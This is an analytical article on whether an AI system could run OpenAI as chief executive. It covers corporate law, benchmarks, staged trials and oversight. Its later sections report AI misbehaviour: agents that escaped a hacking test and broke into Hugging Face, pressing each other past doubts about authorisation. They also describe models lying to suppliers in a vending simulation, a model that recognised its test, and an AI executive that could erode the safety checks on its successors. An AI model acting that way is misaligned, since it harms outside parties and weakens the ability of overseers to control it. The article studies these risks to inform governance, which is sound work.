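Suppose OpenAI signs a ten-billion-dollar contract for a data centre, about the size of its deal with the chip maker Cerebras, and the expected demand never arrives. The company owes the money whether a person or an AI system made the decision. Delaware has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a binding contract even if no human reviewed the terms. It is harder to say whether shareholders, suing on the company's behalf, could recover any of the loss from the people in charge.

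Shareholders who sued would start at a disadvantage because of the business judgment rule. As *AI In The C-Suite* (2026) explains, Delaware courts presume that directors acted in the company's interest and will not review an ordinary business decision just because it turned out badly. Shareholders have to show something worse, such as a conflict of interest, bad faith or gross negligence. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court found gross negligence when the directors of Trans Union approved a sale of the company at a two-hour meeting, without having seen the agreement.

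Directors also have a duty of oversight, which a Delaware court set out in the 1996 *Caremark* case. They break it only through a "sustained or systematic failure" to oversee the company, such as having no reporting system at all, according to the passage reproduced in *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box*. In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the same court held that officers owe this duty too. Officers must watch for serious problems in their own area and report them, and a chief executive's area is the whole company.

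Courts have mostly applied the duty of oversight to lawbreaking. In 2009 the Delaware court refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to foresee losses on subprime mortgages, because that was a business risk. Building a data centre that nobody needs is also a business risk. Directors would be more likely to be held liable if an AI system had bribed an official to get the building permit and they had no means of finding out.

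#### An AI system with the title

If OpenAI's board appointed an AI model as chief executive and the model signed the contract, shareholders would sue the directors for appointing it, since they could not usefully sue the model itself. They would also sue the directors for approving the contract if it had come before the board, as a contract of this size normally would.

The directors would want to argue that they relied on expert advice. Section 141(e) "fully" protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers, employees or board committees, or on experts whom the company selected with reasonable care. An AI system's recommendation fits this list badly. If the model cannot legally be an officer, it is not an employee or an expert "person" either. Its report might count as a company record, but the directors' defence would then depend on an untested reading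 of the statute.

OpenAI's directors and officers also could not shift the blame to a supplier, because OpenAI would be supplying the AI itself. Even when a company uses someone else's AI tool, The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) argues that the company and the directors and officers who oversee its systems are liable for getting the arrangement wrong, not the vendor.

#### A human chief executive who follows the system's advice

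This is close to the arrangement Altman outlined to Tyler Cowen, in which the AI makes the decisions and he is the public face. In law he would still be the chief executive, and the decision to sign would be his. The business judgment rule would very likely protect him if he had questioned the AI's demand forecast, asked his engineers about it and compared other offers. If he had signed out of habit, shareholders could call that gross negligence.

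Altman would have less legal protection as chief executive than the directors would, in two respects. Section 141(e) protects members of the board and its committees but does not mention officers, so Altman could invoke it for his decisions as a director but not clearly for those he made as chief executive. Delaware also lets a company's certificate of incorporation excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions. Since 2022 it can excuse senior officers too, but not from claims brought by the company or by shareholders on its behalf. A chief executive who merely passed on an AI's decisions could therefore face more personal risk than the directors, and could also understand less of what he signed.

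If a human figurehead held the office, the directors would have received a report from a human officer, which section 141(e) covers. A cautious board therefore has a legal reason to prefer a figurehead to an AI officer, even if the same model makes the decision.

#### A board that delegates defined decisions

The board could also pass a resolution allowing an AI system to sign data centre contracts with approved suppliers, up to a fixed amount, and requiring it to refer everything else to a person. Delaware law permits this kind of delegation. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), the state's Supreme Court treated an informed decision to delegate as a business judgment, though directors may not give up their core responsibility for managing the company.

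After the contract failed, a court would look mainly at how the directors had set the system's limits. They would be fairly safe if they had tested it on smaller contracts, put a human officer in charge of monitoring it and kept the power to stop it. A resolution that let it commit ten billion dollars without review would come much closer to abdication.

But the limits might not protect the company from the builder. If the system signed a contract beyond its authority, the contract could still bind OpenAI if the company had led the builder to reasonably believe that the system was allowed to sign. The board would be wise to tell suppliers about the limits in advance.

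Delegation would give a clearer record of who decided what than the other arrangements. It is also the furthest from what Altman proposed, because the board would hand over his job one decision at a time.

Shareholders would probably recover little in any of these cases, but the same is true when human executives sign bad contracts. A chief executive who makes an honest mistake loses his job and reputation but seldom his own money, and losing a job or reputation need not matter to a model. The legal difference between a human and a model is greater for fraud, because a person can go to prison.

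### The signature on the accounts

American law threatens prison most directly in its rules on company accounts. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires a listed company's principal executive and financial officers to certify each annual and quarterly report. OpenAI has postponed its listing but would have to comply once it listed.

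Under section 302 of the act, both officers state that they have reviewed the report and that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood and presents the company's finances fairly. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls and confirm that they have told the auditors about any fraud involving management. Under section 906, an officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, and one who does so wilfully faces up to twenty.

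A company could not avoid this signing duty by leaving the chief executive's post empty, because the duty also falls on anyone "performing similar functions". An AI chief executive could not have an assistant sign for it either, because Securities and Exchange Commission rules forbid signing under a power of attorney. The principal executive officer must also sign the registration statement for a company's first public offering of shares.

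A listed OpenAI would therefore need a person near the top who could honestly certify its financial reports. That person could use AI to check the accounts, as executives already rely on accountants and written assurances from their managers. But anyone facing prison for a false certificate would want the power to question the AI and delay a report until the answers made sense. A person with that much authority would be more than a figurehead, so the certification rule limits a full handover more than the wording of section 142 does.

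### Companies that have announced AI executives

Several companies outside the United States have already given AI systems senior titles, but the titles are a poor guide to what the systems could decide.

| Company | System and position | Formal power |
|---|---|---|
| NetDragon, a Chinese online games company | Tang Yu, "rotating CEO" of its main subsidiary, 2022 | A chief executive's title; the parent company kept its human management |
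| International Holding Company (IHC), Abu Dhabi | Aiden Insight, board observer, 2024 | None; observers do not vote |
| Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund | SKAI, board member, 2025 | A vote, according to the fund |

NetDragon called Tang Yu a virtual humanoid robot and said the system would speed up workflows, analyse data for daily decisions and help manage risk. Many companies use software for such work without giving it a job title. NetDragon did not identify any large investment or dismissal that Tang Yu could order against the wishes of the company's human managers. The appointment is weak evidence that an AI system has run a company of that size.

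IHC claimed less for Aiden Insight, an adviser that analyses data and follows the board's discussions while the directors make the decisions. A Delaware company could probably already create the same role, because section 141 restricts who can be a director but not who can attend a meeting.

SKAI is the most serious of these precedents because its vote can change the outcome, but the vote's legal force is uncertain. Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies reserves board seats for individuals, although the fund also operates under its own statute. The government owns the fund, and a government that wants to showcase its AI policy can tolerate legal doubts about a board vote that private investors might challenge in court. SKAI also has only one vote on a board of people, which gives it much less authority than a chief executive.

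Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, may be a better precedent than any of them, because the AI agent that runs it doesn't need a seat on a board to do so. The shop opened in April 2026 as an experiment. The agent, called Luna, decides on stock, prices and daily operations and hires the staff, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026).

### Putting software in control of a legal entity

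The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued for more than a decade that software can control a company in the United States without new legislation. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), a form of business whose owners can arrange its management almost as they like. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern (2019) took the view that a robot could buy a house, though he expected a hundred lawyers out of a hundred to deny it.

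A founder sets up an LLC whose operating agreement obliges it to do whatever a particular program decides. The founder gives the LLC some property and then withdraws, leaving the program in control. LLC laws often dissolve a company that has no members, so a later version of the method uses two LLCs. The founder makes each LLC a member of the other before withdrawing from both.

If the method works, it is because an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to an algorithm's output (Bayern, 2016, *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*). The software controls a legal person without becoming one, because the LLC can own property, make contracts and go to court.

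Some critics reply that judges would find a way to stop this, because it is too far from legal experience or because they fear robots. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) rejects these objections. The objections are predictions about judges, and nobody can settle them until a case reaches a court. Government Technology reported that Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thinks an AI agent probably could not start an LLC by itself because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. That would not rule out Bayern's method, in which a person starts the LLC and then leaves.

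Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that software could control companies in this way, but considered it dangerous because such a company could commit crimes with no human to punish. LoPucki also doubted that the states would prevent such companies, because states compete for registration fees.

OpenAI Group is a corporation and must keep its human board, so Bayern's method could at most give it AI-run subsidiaries. A bold board might appoint an AI-controlled LLC as chief executive, since section 142 does not clearly bar a company from serving as an officer. But OpenAI Group would still need a person to certify its accounts once it was listed.

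### Delaware's proposed AI companies

Delaware may soon offer a more open way for an AI system to run a company. A subcommittee of the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) worked on a supervised trial of AI agents in corporate governance. The draft bill of June 2026 would create a new kind of business for the trial, the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage each AIC, which would have exactly one member, either a person or a Delaware business. Quinn reports that the bill was still a draft in mid-November. To pass, it would need the votes of three-fifths of each house's members.

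OpenAI Group could not turn itself into an AIC because it has many shareholders, but it could become the single member of one and so let a model run a subsidiary. A committee with ten voting members would decide on its application. One of them is the state's attorney general, who already supervises OpenAI's nonprofit. Each test could last up to 24 months, within a 30-month programme.

The draft also provides for an emergency stand-in, which Altman's plan does not. If an AIC loses its AI manager, the member must run the business itself until it designates a new manager, which it must do within 30 days. The member must be able to shut the agent down, and the Secretary of State could suspend the test immediately.

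The most disputed part of the draft is the protection it gives to owners. If the AIC had adequate capital, the member would not be liable for the AI's actions, except in cases of fraud, wilful lawbreaking or business outside the company's stated purpose. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October 2026 asking for documents about the plan. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that he warned of federal legislation to restrict state AI programmes, and that the law professor Andrew Baker found the protection too generous. In *Alternative Entities*, the corporate lawyer John Jenkins (2026) asked why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films.

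The protection may be weaker than its critics fear. Under the draft, the member must keep adding money whenever the AIC's assets fall below its debts plus a minimum reserve, and creditors can enforce that obligation. Suppose OpenAI's AIC had one billion dollars and owed ten billion for the failed data centre. Read literally, this rule would make OpenAI cover the difference. But another section frees the member from personal liability for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", so a court would have to reconcile the two. Jenkins notes that the legal scholar Ann Lipton also doubts whether the owners would get the protection the drafters intended.

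### Whether legal personhood hides human responsibility

Comer's objection applies to every proposal for giving AI systems a legal identity. If the law treats a system as the one that acted, the people who built it, profited from it and could have stopped it may escape blame. Companies have an incentive to shift blame this way. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own wrong advice about a fare. The tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline pay.

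Supporters of the AIC reply that a legal identity makes responsibility easier to assign. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, argue that this identity gives victims a "defined target" for damages, and that AI commerce would otherwise move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. The draft partly supports them. It presumes that an AI agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and intends the foreseeable results of its acts, so a victim would not have to prove what the AI actually knew or intended.

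Both have an interest in the plan, as The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out. Patibanda-Sanchez would run the programme, and John Nay heads Norm Ai, the firm leading its private side. Delaware also earns more than $2 billion a year from corporate taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue, which is the incentive LoPucki warned about. Their case would be easier to check if the trial were public, but the draft exempts companies' records from the state's freedom of information law. The committee would have to publish a final report, but only after the last test ended.

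Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) give a more ambitious reply in *How to Count AIs*. They propose an "algorithmic corporation" that people own and AI systems run. Every action would carry a digital certificate identifying the corporation, so a court could trace the action to the owners. They also think that suing the owners will not be enough, because capable agents may do harm without telling anyone. They argue that if the corporation holds assets the agents need for their goals, the threat of losing those assets will deter the agents themselves.

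This depends on the agents having stable goals and caring about future losses. It also addresses a problem that OpenAI would hardly have. Arbel and colleagues mainly worry about swarms of agents that copy themselves and vanish, leaving nobody to sue. If a model ran OpenAI, it would be clear which company to sue and who had appointed the model.

Other scholars would go further and allow AI systems on the board. Daeenabi (2025) argues in *Beyond Human Oversight* that the usual reasons for requiring human directors fail and that AI directors could be useful in ways that people cannot. Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, considers AI systems as directors and officers, but assumes that they have become self-aware and gained legal personhood.

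Neither change would make it easier to hold someone responsible at OpenAI. An AI director could vote, but it could not lose savings or go to prison, and shareholders would still look for a human to sue. Existing rules already let OpenAI use an AI system's judgment without making the system a legal person. A new legal status would mainly let the company remove the human who now has to answer for that judgment, and OpenAI's board has not yet given a reason for wanting that.

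## How to test whether an AI system could do the job

OpenAI's directors could learn a lot about how well an AI system would run the company before giving it any authority. They would first have to divide the job into parts, because a system may be excellent at one and useless at another. A chief executive allocates money and computing power, sets strategy, hires and dismisses senior people, negotiates, handles crises and represents the company. The best-documented experiments with AI managers involve small shops and simulated vending machines, which require only some of those skills.

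### What competence would look like

Negotiation is the easiest part of the job to test, because a deal has a price and usually ends quickly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents running on the company's Claude models traded goods for its staff without asking anyone to approve a sale. Anthropic ran the market four times, once to decide which goods changed hands and three times for study. A board could learn more about an AI negotiator than about a human one by repeating a negotiation this way, because a human executive would remember the earlier rounds. But a chip supplier with lawyers and other customers is much harder to deal with than colleagues swapping belongings.

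The directors could use past decisions to test how a system allocates money and computing power. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model, and the following week the computing power for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that extra work on other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. The directors could give an AI system the information OpenAI had that week and ask how it would have divided the computing power. But they would not know how its alternative would have turned out, and a newer model might have learned the actual outcome in training. A better test would use new decisions, with the directors recording the system's answer before anyone acts.

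Strategy is even harder to test, because a company makes few large strategic choices and waits years for the results. The directors could ask the system for a forecast with every recommendation. If it proposed a new device, for example, it would also have to estimate first-year sales and the probability of reaching them. Good forecasts don't guarantee good strategy, but a board can collect hundreds of forecasts while it waits for the results of one strategic choice.

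The system could rank job candidates using the same files and interviews as the managers, and the board could compare its ranking with how the recruits perform a year later. This comparison would leave out the people OpenAI rejected. Luna, the AI shopkeeper at Andon Market, already hires staff, but a bad shop assistant does far less damage than a bad head of research. Altman said on Conversations with Tyler that he takes longer to get to know hardware people before he delegates to them, because their projects take longer and mistakes cost more. Dismissals are nearly impossible to test, because nobody sees how the person would have done if they had stayed.

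Representing the company depends as much on other people's acceptance as on the system's skill. A model could write an excellent speech years before a prime minister would take a call from it. To test this acceptance, the board could send the system to low-stakes meetings with customers and then ask the customers whether they would sign a contract based on what it told them.

### Staging a crisis

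Crises are rare, so a board would have to stage them. Researchers at the University of Cambridge did so in 2024 with a computer simulation in which players ran a car company. The players were students, senior executives and GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. That September, Hamza Mudassir and colleagues reported in Harvard Business Review that GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures.

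When the simulation then produced market shocks like those of the Covid-19 pandemic, its virtual board dismissed GPT-4o sooner than it did the best students. GPT-4o had pursued growth and profit as if conditions would stay the same, while the students had kept inventories low and avoided rigid contracts. The senior executives made much the same mistake and were also dismissed early.

GPT-4o is several generations old, so its score has little bearing on current models, but the experiment's design is more relevant. If the researchers had stopped the game before the shocks, they would have ranked the wrong player first. A board that tested an AI system only in good years could make the same mistake.

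### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, to test an AI system on a real but tiny business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran an automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month.

The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could find suppliers, set prices, manage stock and deal with customers, but it lost money. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) says that mischievous employees talked it into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Claudius also once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

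The second phase went better. According to AllMind's *Project Vend*, Anthropic moved Claudius to the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and gave it web search, a customer database and a view of its stock. It also added an agent to design merchandise and another, called Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive. The business grew to three locations and became profitable. However, The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that legal problems and manipulation by customers remained serious obstacles. One progress note showed $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000, or less than 18 percent.

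IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the model, instructions, tools and roles all changed together, so nobody can tell which change helped or whether the AI chief executive caused the recovery. A board would have the same problem if it upgraded the model halfway through a trial.

A similar kiosk in a newspaper's offices failed even though a second AI agent, acting as chief executive, supervised the one running it. The business started with $1,000, and Futurism reports that it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. If customers can talk one agent into a bad purchase, they may well be able to persuade a supervisor built on a similar model too.

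Andon Labs has continued with real businesses. Besides Luna, it has an agent called Mona, which has closed business deals and brought in 44,000 Swedish kronor (very roughly $5,000) in sales, according to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*. Mona lost money on one event for the sake of publicity. Human managers do that too, and a single event can't show whether the publicity justified the loss or was a poor excuse for it.

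### Vending-Bench

Tests in a real shop are slow and can't be repeated with the same customers, so Andon Labs also built a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*. A model receives $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches for suppliers, bargains with them by email, moves stock and sets prices. Demand depends on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

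Suppliers in the simulation may also quote absurd prices or switch the goods, deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go bankrupt, and customers demand refunds. A full run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, so it is a good test of whether a model stays coherent for a long time.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published on 24 September, gives these average balances at the end of the year:

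| Model | Developer | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |

The best models now turn $500 into about $15,000, and progress has been fast. Grok 4.3, an earlier version of Musk's model, finished with $35. Running a model for a simulated year costs $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with Sol, which is little compared with executive pay.

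Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, and Astra reaches about a quarter of that. The best score has risen by about $822 a month. At that pace models would need almost five more years to reach $63,000, though progress in AI seldom follows a straight line for that long. The target is also a calculation that assumes earnings of $206 a day for 302 days, not a score from people who played the game. An ordinary shopkeeper might do worse than Astra, and a board would need a comparison with ordinary people more than one with the theoretical best.

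The ranking is also a reason not to pass the job automatically to each new release. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, the model it replaced, so a newer version can be a worse manager.

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, the Arena, where several models run machines at the same location and can start price wars or trade with one another. GPT-6 Sol won three of four games there in September. It averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. All three earned less than when they ran a machine without competitors. Some of the models' profits came from lying to suppliers, so the final balance overstates how well they would do in a business that had to keep its suppliers.

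Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, finished only twelfth in the single-player test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese account of Andon Labs' findings, explains that the model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it, including how the simulation sets demand. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. Its orders were also too small to get wholesale prices.

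The score doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 would have run a real vending machine better or just as timidly, because the model was responding to an exam rather than to the market a manager has to deal with. Published simulations will become less useful as more models learn about them in training, so a board should rely mainly on private cases and real decisions with small stakes.

### How much work AI leads inside AI companies

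AI companies have begun to measure how much of their own work AI does, which is a closer test of Altman's plan than having AI run a vending machine. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from 1 percent in March. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters report, AI collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the research work in August. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured.

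"Led" therefore means that Claude does more than collaborate but a person still supervises, much as a head of department supervises staff who lead their own projects. The scale came from Epoch AI, an independent research group, but Anthropic's own models rated the work. They might rate Claude's part too generously, or miss a hallway conversation in which a researcher had the idea.

Asking the staff does not solve the problem. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey about the use of the company's models. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence of the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, wording and coarse questions, and noted that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

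Cowen asked Altman when AI would run 85 percent of one significant OpenAI division, whereas Anthropic's figure is the share of tasks that Claude leads. Claude could lead 85 percent of the tasks in a research department while people still chose every project and set every budget. If Anthropic's figure kept rising by five percentage points a month, it would pass 85 percent in about August 2027, well within the few years Altman allowed, but that would not show that AI was running the department.

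OpenAI's data suggest that this gap is wide. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly warns that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The agents write code, watch experiments and solve technical problems, but high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of their output. OpenAI states that people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or release a system, which are the decisions a chief executive makes.

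The agents also need help with shorter tasks. According to OpenAI, humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, so this measurement also depends on a model's rating.

OpenAI said in September that it had met its first target, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher it now wants by March 2028 would also work under human supervision, so meeting that target would not show that an AI can run a company. Cowen and Altman were more ambitious about small firms. Cowen expected two or three people with AI to be running billion-dollar companies by about spring 2028, and Altman thought it could happen sooner.

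One Anthropic experiment came closer to testing managerial judgment. It compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. That is quick progress on something that looks like taste, but a research step usually proves right or wrong within days, so researchers and models both get far more practice at it than anyone gets at buying companies.

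Models can also work for longer without help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours. The Next Web reports that the length of tasks models can manage doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, seven more doublings would bring 16 hours to about 2,000, a full working year, in a little over two years. But much of a chief executive's work lacks the definite end and checkable answer that METR's tasks have.

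Ordinary office work is a useful check on all these figures. Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from the group's own work and found that none met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). A system that falls short as a research group's employee is unlikely to be ready to run OpenAI.

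### How small error rates add up

A chief executive also has to be reliable over a long series of decisions. Suppose an AI system gets 99 percent of its decisions right and makes 500 important ones in a year. If the errors are independent, meaning that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance of a year without any error is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times:

0.99^500 ≈ 0.007, or about 0.7 percent.

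A system that made 500 decisions a year with 99 percent reliability would make five mistakes on average. To have a 90 percent chance of an error-free year, it would need to be 0.9^(1/500), or about 99.98 percent, reliable on each decision. That allows roughly one error in 4,700 decisions.

No human chief executive comes near that standard, and companies survive because they can correct most mistakes. They can let a bad hire go, or change a wrong price the next morning. If only ten of the 500 decisions were irreversible, a system with 99 percent reliability would get all ten right about 90 percent of the time. A board would do well to identify those ten and keep them for people.

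Checking the system's decisions helps as much as using a better model would. If reviewers caught 98 percent of its errors in time to prevent harm, one decision in 5,000 would go wrong, and the chance of a year without a harmful error would again be about 90 percent. Anthropic already checks its research agents this way, with a screening system that examines every action before it takes effect. In August, the system blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion actions, or about one in 47,000.

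The calculation changes again when errors share a cause. A system might have a 1 percent chance of holding a false belief that spoils every decision it makes, such as a belief that demand for computing power can only rise. Its average error rate would still be 1 percent per decision, but it would have a 99 percent chance of a perfect year and a 1 percent chance of getting all 500 decisions wrong. Errors with a shared cause are much harder to correct than independent ones, because each bad decision looks consistent with the others and a second copy of the model would probably approve them all.

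A good record is also weaker evidence when errors share a cause. If errors are independent, 500 correct decisions in a row are decent evidence that the error rate is below about 0.6 percent. But if a fault appears only in a recession, 500 correct decisions during a boom are almost no evidence about it. GPT-4o's run of success in the Cambridge simulation ended similarly.

A board could not prove that an AI system is 99.98 percent reliable by watching it work, even if the system's errors were independent. To be 95 percent confident, the board would need to see about 14,000 decisions without a mistake, which would take 28 years at 500 decisions a year. The directors would have to limit the damage from errors instead of waiting for proof that there will be none.

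### A trial the board could run

OpenAI's board could move authority to an AI system in stages and set the pass marks for each stage before it began. It would first have to choose the standard, which Altman left open in his comments to Forbes. The fairest comparison is with a human chief executive who has the same model as an adviser, because OpenAI could always choose that arrangement instead.

The lengths and pass marks below are only examples, but a board would need numbers about as definite as these.

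| Stage | What the system does | Length | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Recommends a course and makes a forecast, while people decide | One year, 200 decisions | Outside judges prefer its recommendation to the executive's at least 60 percent of the time |
| Decisions with approval | Prepares decisions and carries them out once a person agrees | One year | Approvers catch at least 49 of 50 errors that the board has planted |
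| One division | Runs a division within a fixed budget and spending limits | Two years | Results at least match those of a similar division whose human head uses the same AI |

In the first stage, the human executive should write down each decision before seeing the system's, so that the system's answer doesn't influence theirs. Judges should then compare the two without knowing who wrote which. The test should cover many decisions. With only 50, a system no better than the executive would win at least 60 percent of the comparisons by luck about one time in ten. With 200, that would happen about three times in a thousand. The judges should also review the decisions once some of the results are in, because they can be persuaded by a memo that turns out to be wrong.

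The second stage tests the people who approve proposals as much as the system that makes them. Approvers who see a hundred good proposals in a row tend to stop reading carefully, and their approval then does little to catch mistakes. Planting errors in some proposals would reveal this early. The errors should include plausible ones, such as a forecast that counts the same customer twice, because even an inattentive approver would probably notice an obvious one.

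For the third stage, OpenAI should choose an area like advertising, where results arrive quickly and most mistakes are reversible. Research would be a poor choice because the system could influence its own training. The board should also hold an unannounced crisis drill, perhaps simulating the loss of a large customer and a data centre in the same week.

People who don't benefit if the system passes should grade every stage of the test. OpenAI would be testing its own product, so the independent directors should hire the graders themselves and keep the test cases away from the teams that train the models.

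If the board used the same model throughout a four-year trial, the model would be badly out of date by the end. The board could let a new version take over only after it had beaten the old one on the saved decisions from the first stage and worked for some months with people approving its decisions. The saved decisions would have to stay out of the new version's training data. Changing the model and its tools at different times would also help the directors tell which change had affected the results.

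If the board began in January 2027 and the system passed every stage at the first attempt, the trial would finish at the end of 2030. By then the system would have run one division, and the directors would have seen few results from its longer-term strategy.

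## Whether an AI chief executive could be trusted and stopped

An AI system could pass every test of competence and still be unfit to run OpenAI, because it could misuse the power that comes with the job. A chief executive controls a company's money, staff and secrets. Chief executives also influence the people who are supposed to supervise them, because directors learn most of what they know about a company from its managers, and employees who raise concerns depend on those managers for promotion. Human chief executives pose the same risk, but an AI chief executive at OpenAI would also direct the training of its own successors, so it could pass its faults on to them.

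### How one model would shape the next

Suppose the board appoints a model, A, just as OpenAI prepares to train its replacement, B.

1. A sets the budget, including how much computing power goes into checking B. The checks are expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the cost of monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the computing power that the monitored models use.
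2. A approves the training plan, which determines the behaviour that OpenAI rewards in B.
3. Models much like A do a lot of the checking. OpenAI expects its models to "soon drive most security work", including defence against other models. Models with similar training may miss the same faults.
4. A rules on the safeguards for B. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company is revising, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them. That group would now work for A.
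5. The board's Safety and Security Committee reviews the decision, relying largely on information from an organisation that A runs.
6. B takes over and starts on the training of its own successor, C.

A mild preference for speed would be enough for an AI chief executive to weaken OpenAI's safety checks, even without a hidden plan. Suppose each new model dropped one in twenty of the remaining checks because they looked redundant. No single cut would look alarming, but after ten generations only about 60 percent of the original checks would remain (0.95^10). With a new model every three months, that would take two and a half years.

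A human chief executive goes through the same steps and may also prefer speed. But Altman cannot train his preferences into the next chief executive, and the people who check his work think differently from him and from one another. The board could break the loop by leaving the second and fourth steps to people. Most companies could do that without changing the chief executive's job, because they don't train AI models. At OpenAI those decisions are a large part of the job, and Altman kept research for himself when he gave Brockman most of the business.

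### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI has some evidence of what its models do when a goal conflicts with a boundary. In July 2026, agents running mainly on an unreleased research model left the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They were looking for solutions to the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which calls the incident a "warning shot".

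The agents' persistence should worry a board. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer the test required, but they wrongly inferred that scoring required more and kept attacking for days without improving their scores. Human managers can behave like this too. Employees of the bank Wells Fargo opened accounts without customers' permission when they could not meet their sales targets honestly.

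Some agents did recognize the boundary. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then cited its goal. Another hesitated over a similar doubt, and a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. An AI chief executive managing thousands of agents would receive such messages all day.

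OpenAI also understood the problem late. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent communicating with other agents and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how much of this was happening. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alert that led the company to the cause.

The incident is weaker evidence about an AI chief executive than it first appears, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and the test rewarded hacking. A model running a company would presumably work with its safeguards on. But it would start with the passwords, budget and authority that the July agents had to take for themselves. OpenAI can try to confine a model during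 a test, but a chief executive needs access to the company to do its job.

In Shontell's *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (2026), Altman called the response to the break-in OpenAI's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy, but he resisted calling this and similar incidents a total loss of control. In August he said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Any AI that replaced him would come from the same line of models.

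### The training pause of 20 September to 1 October

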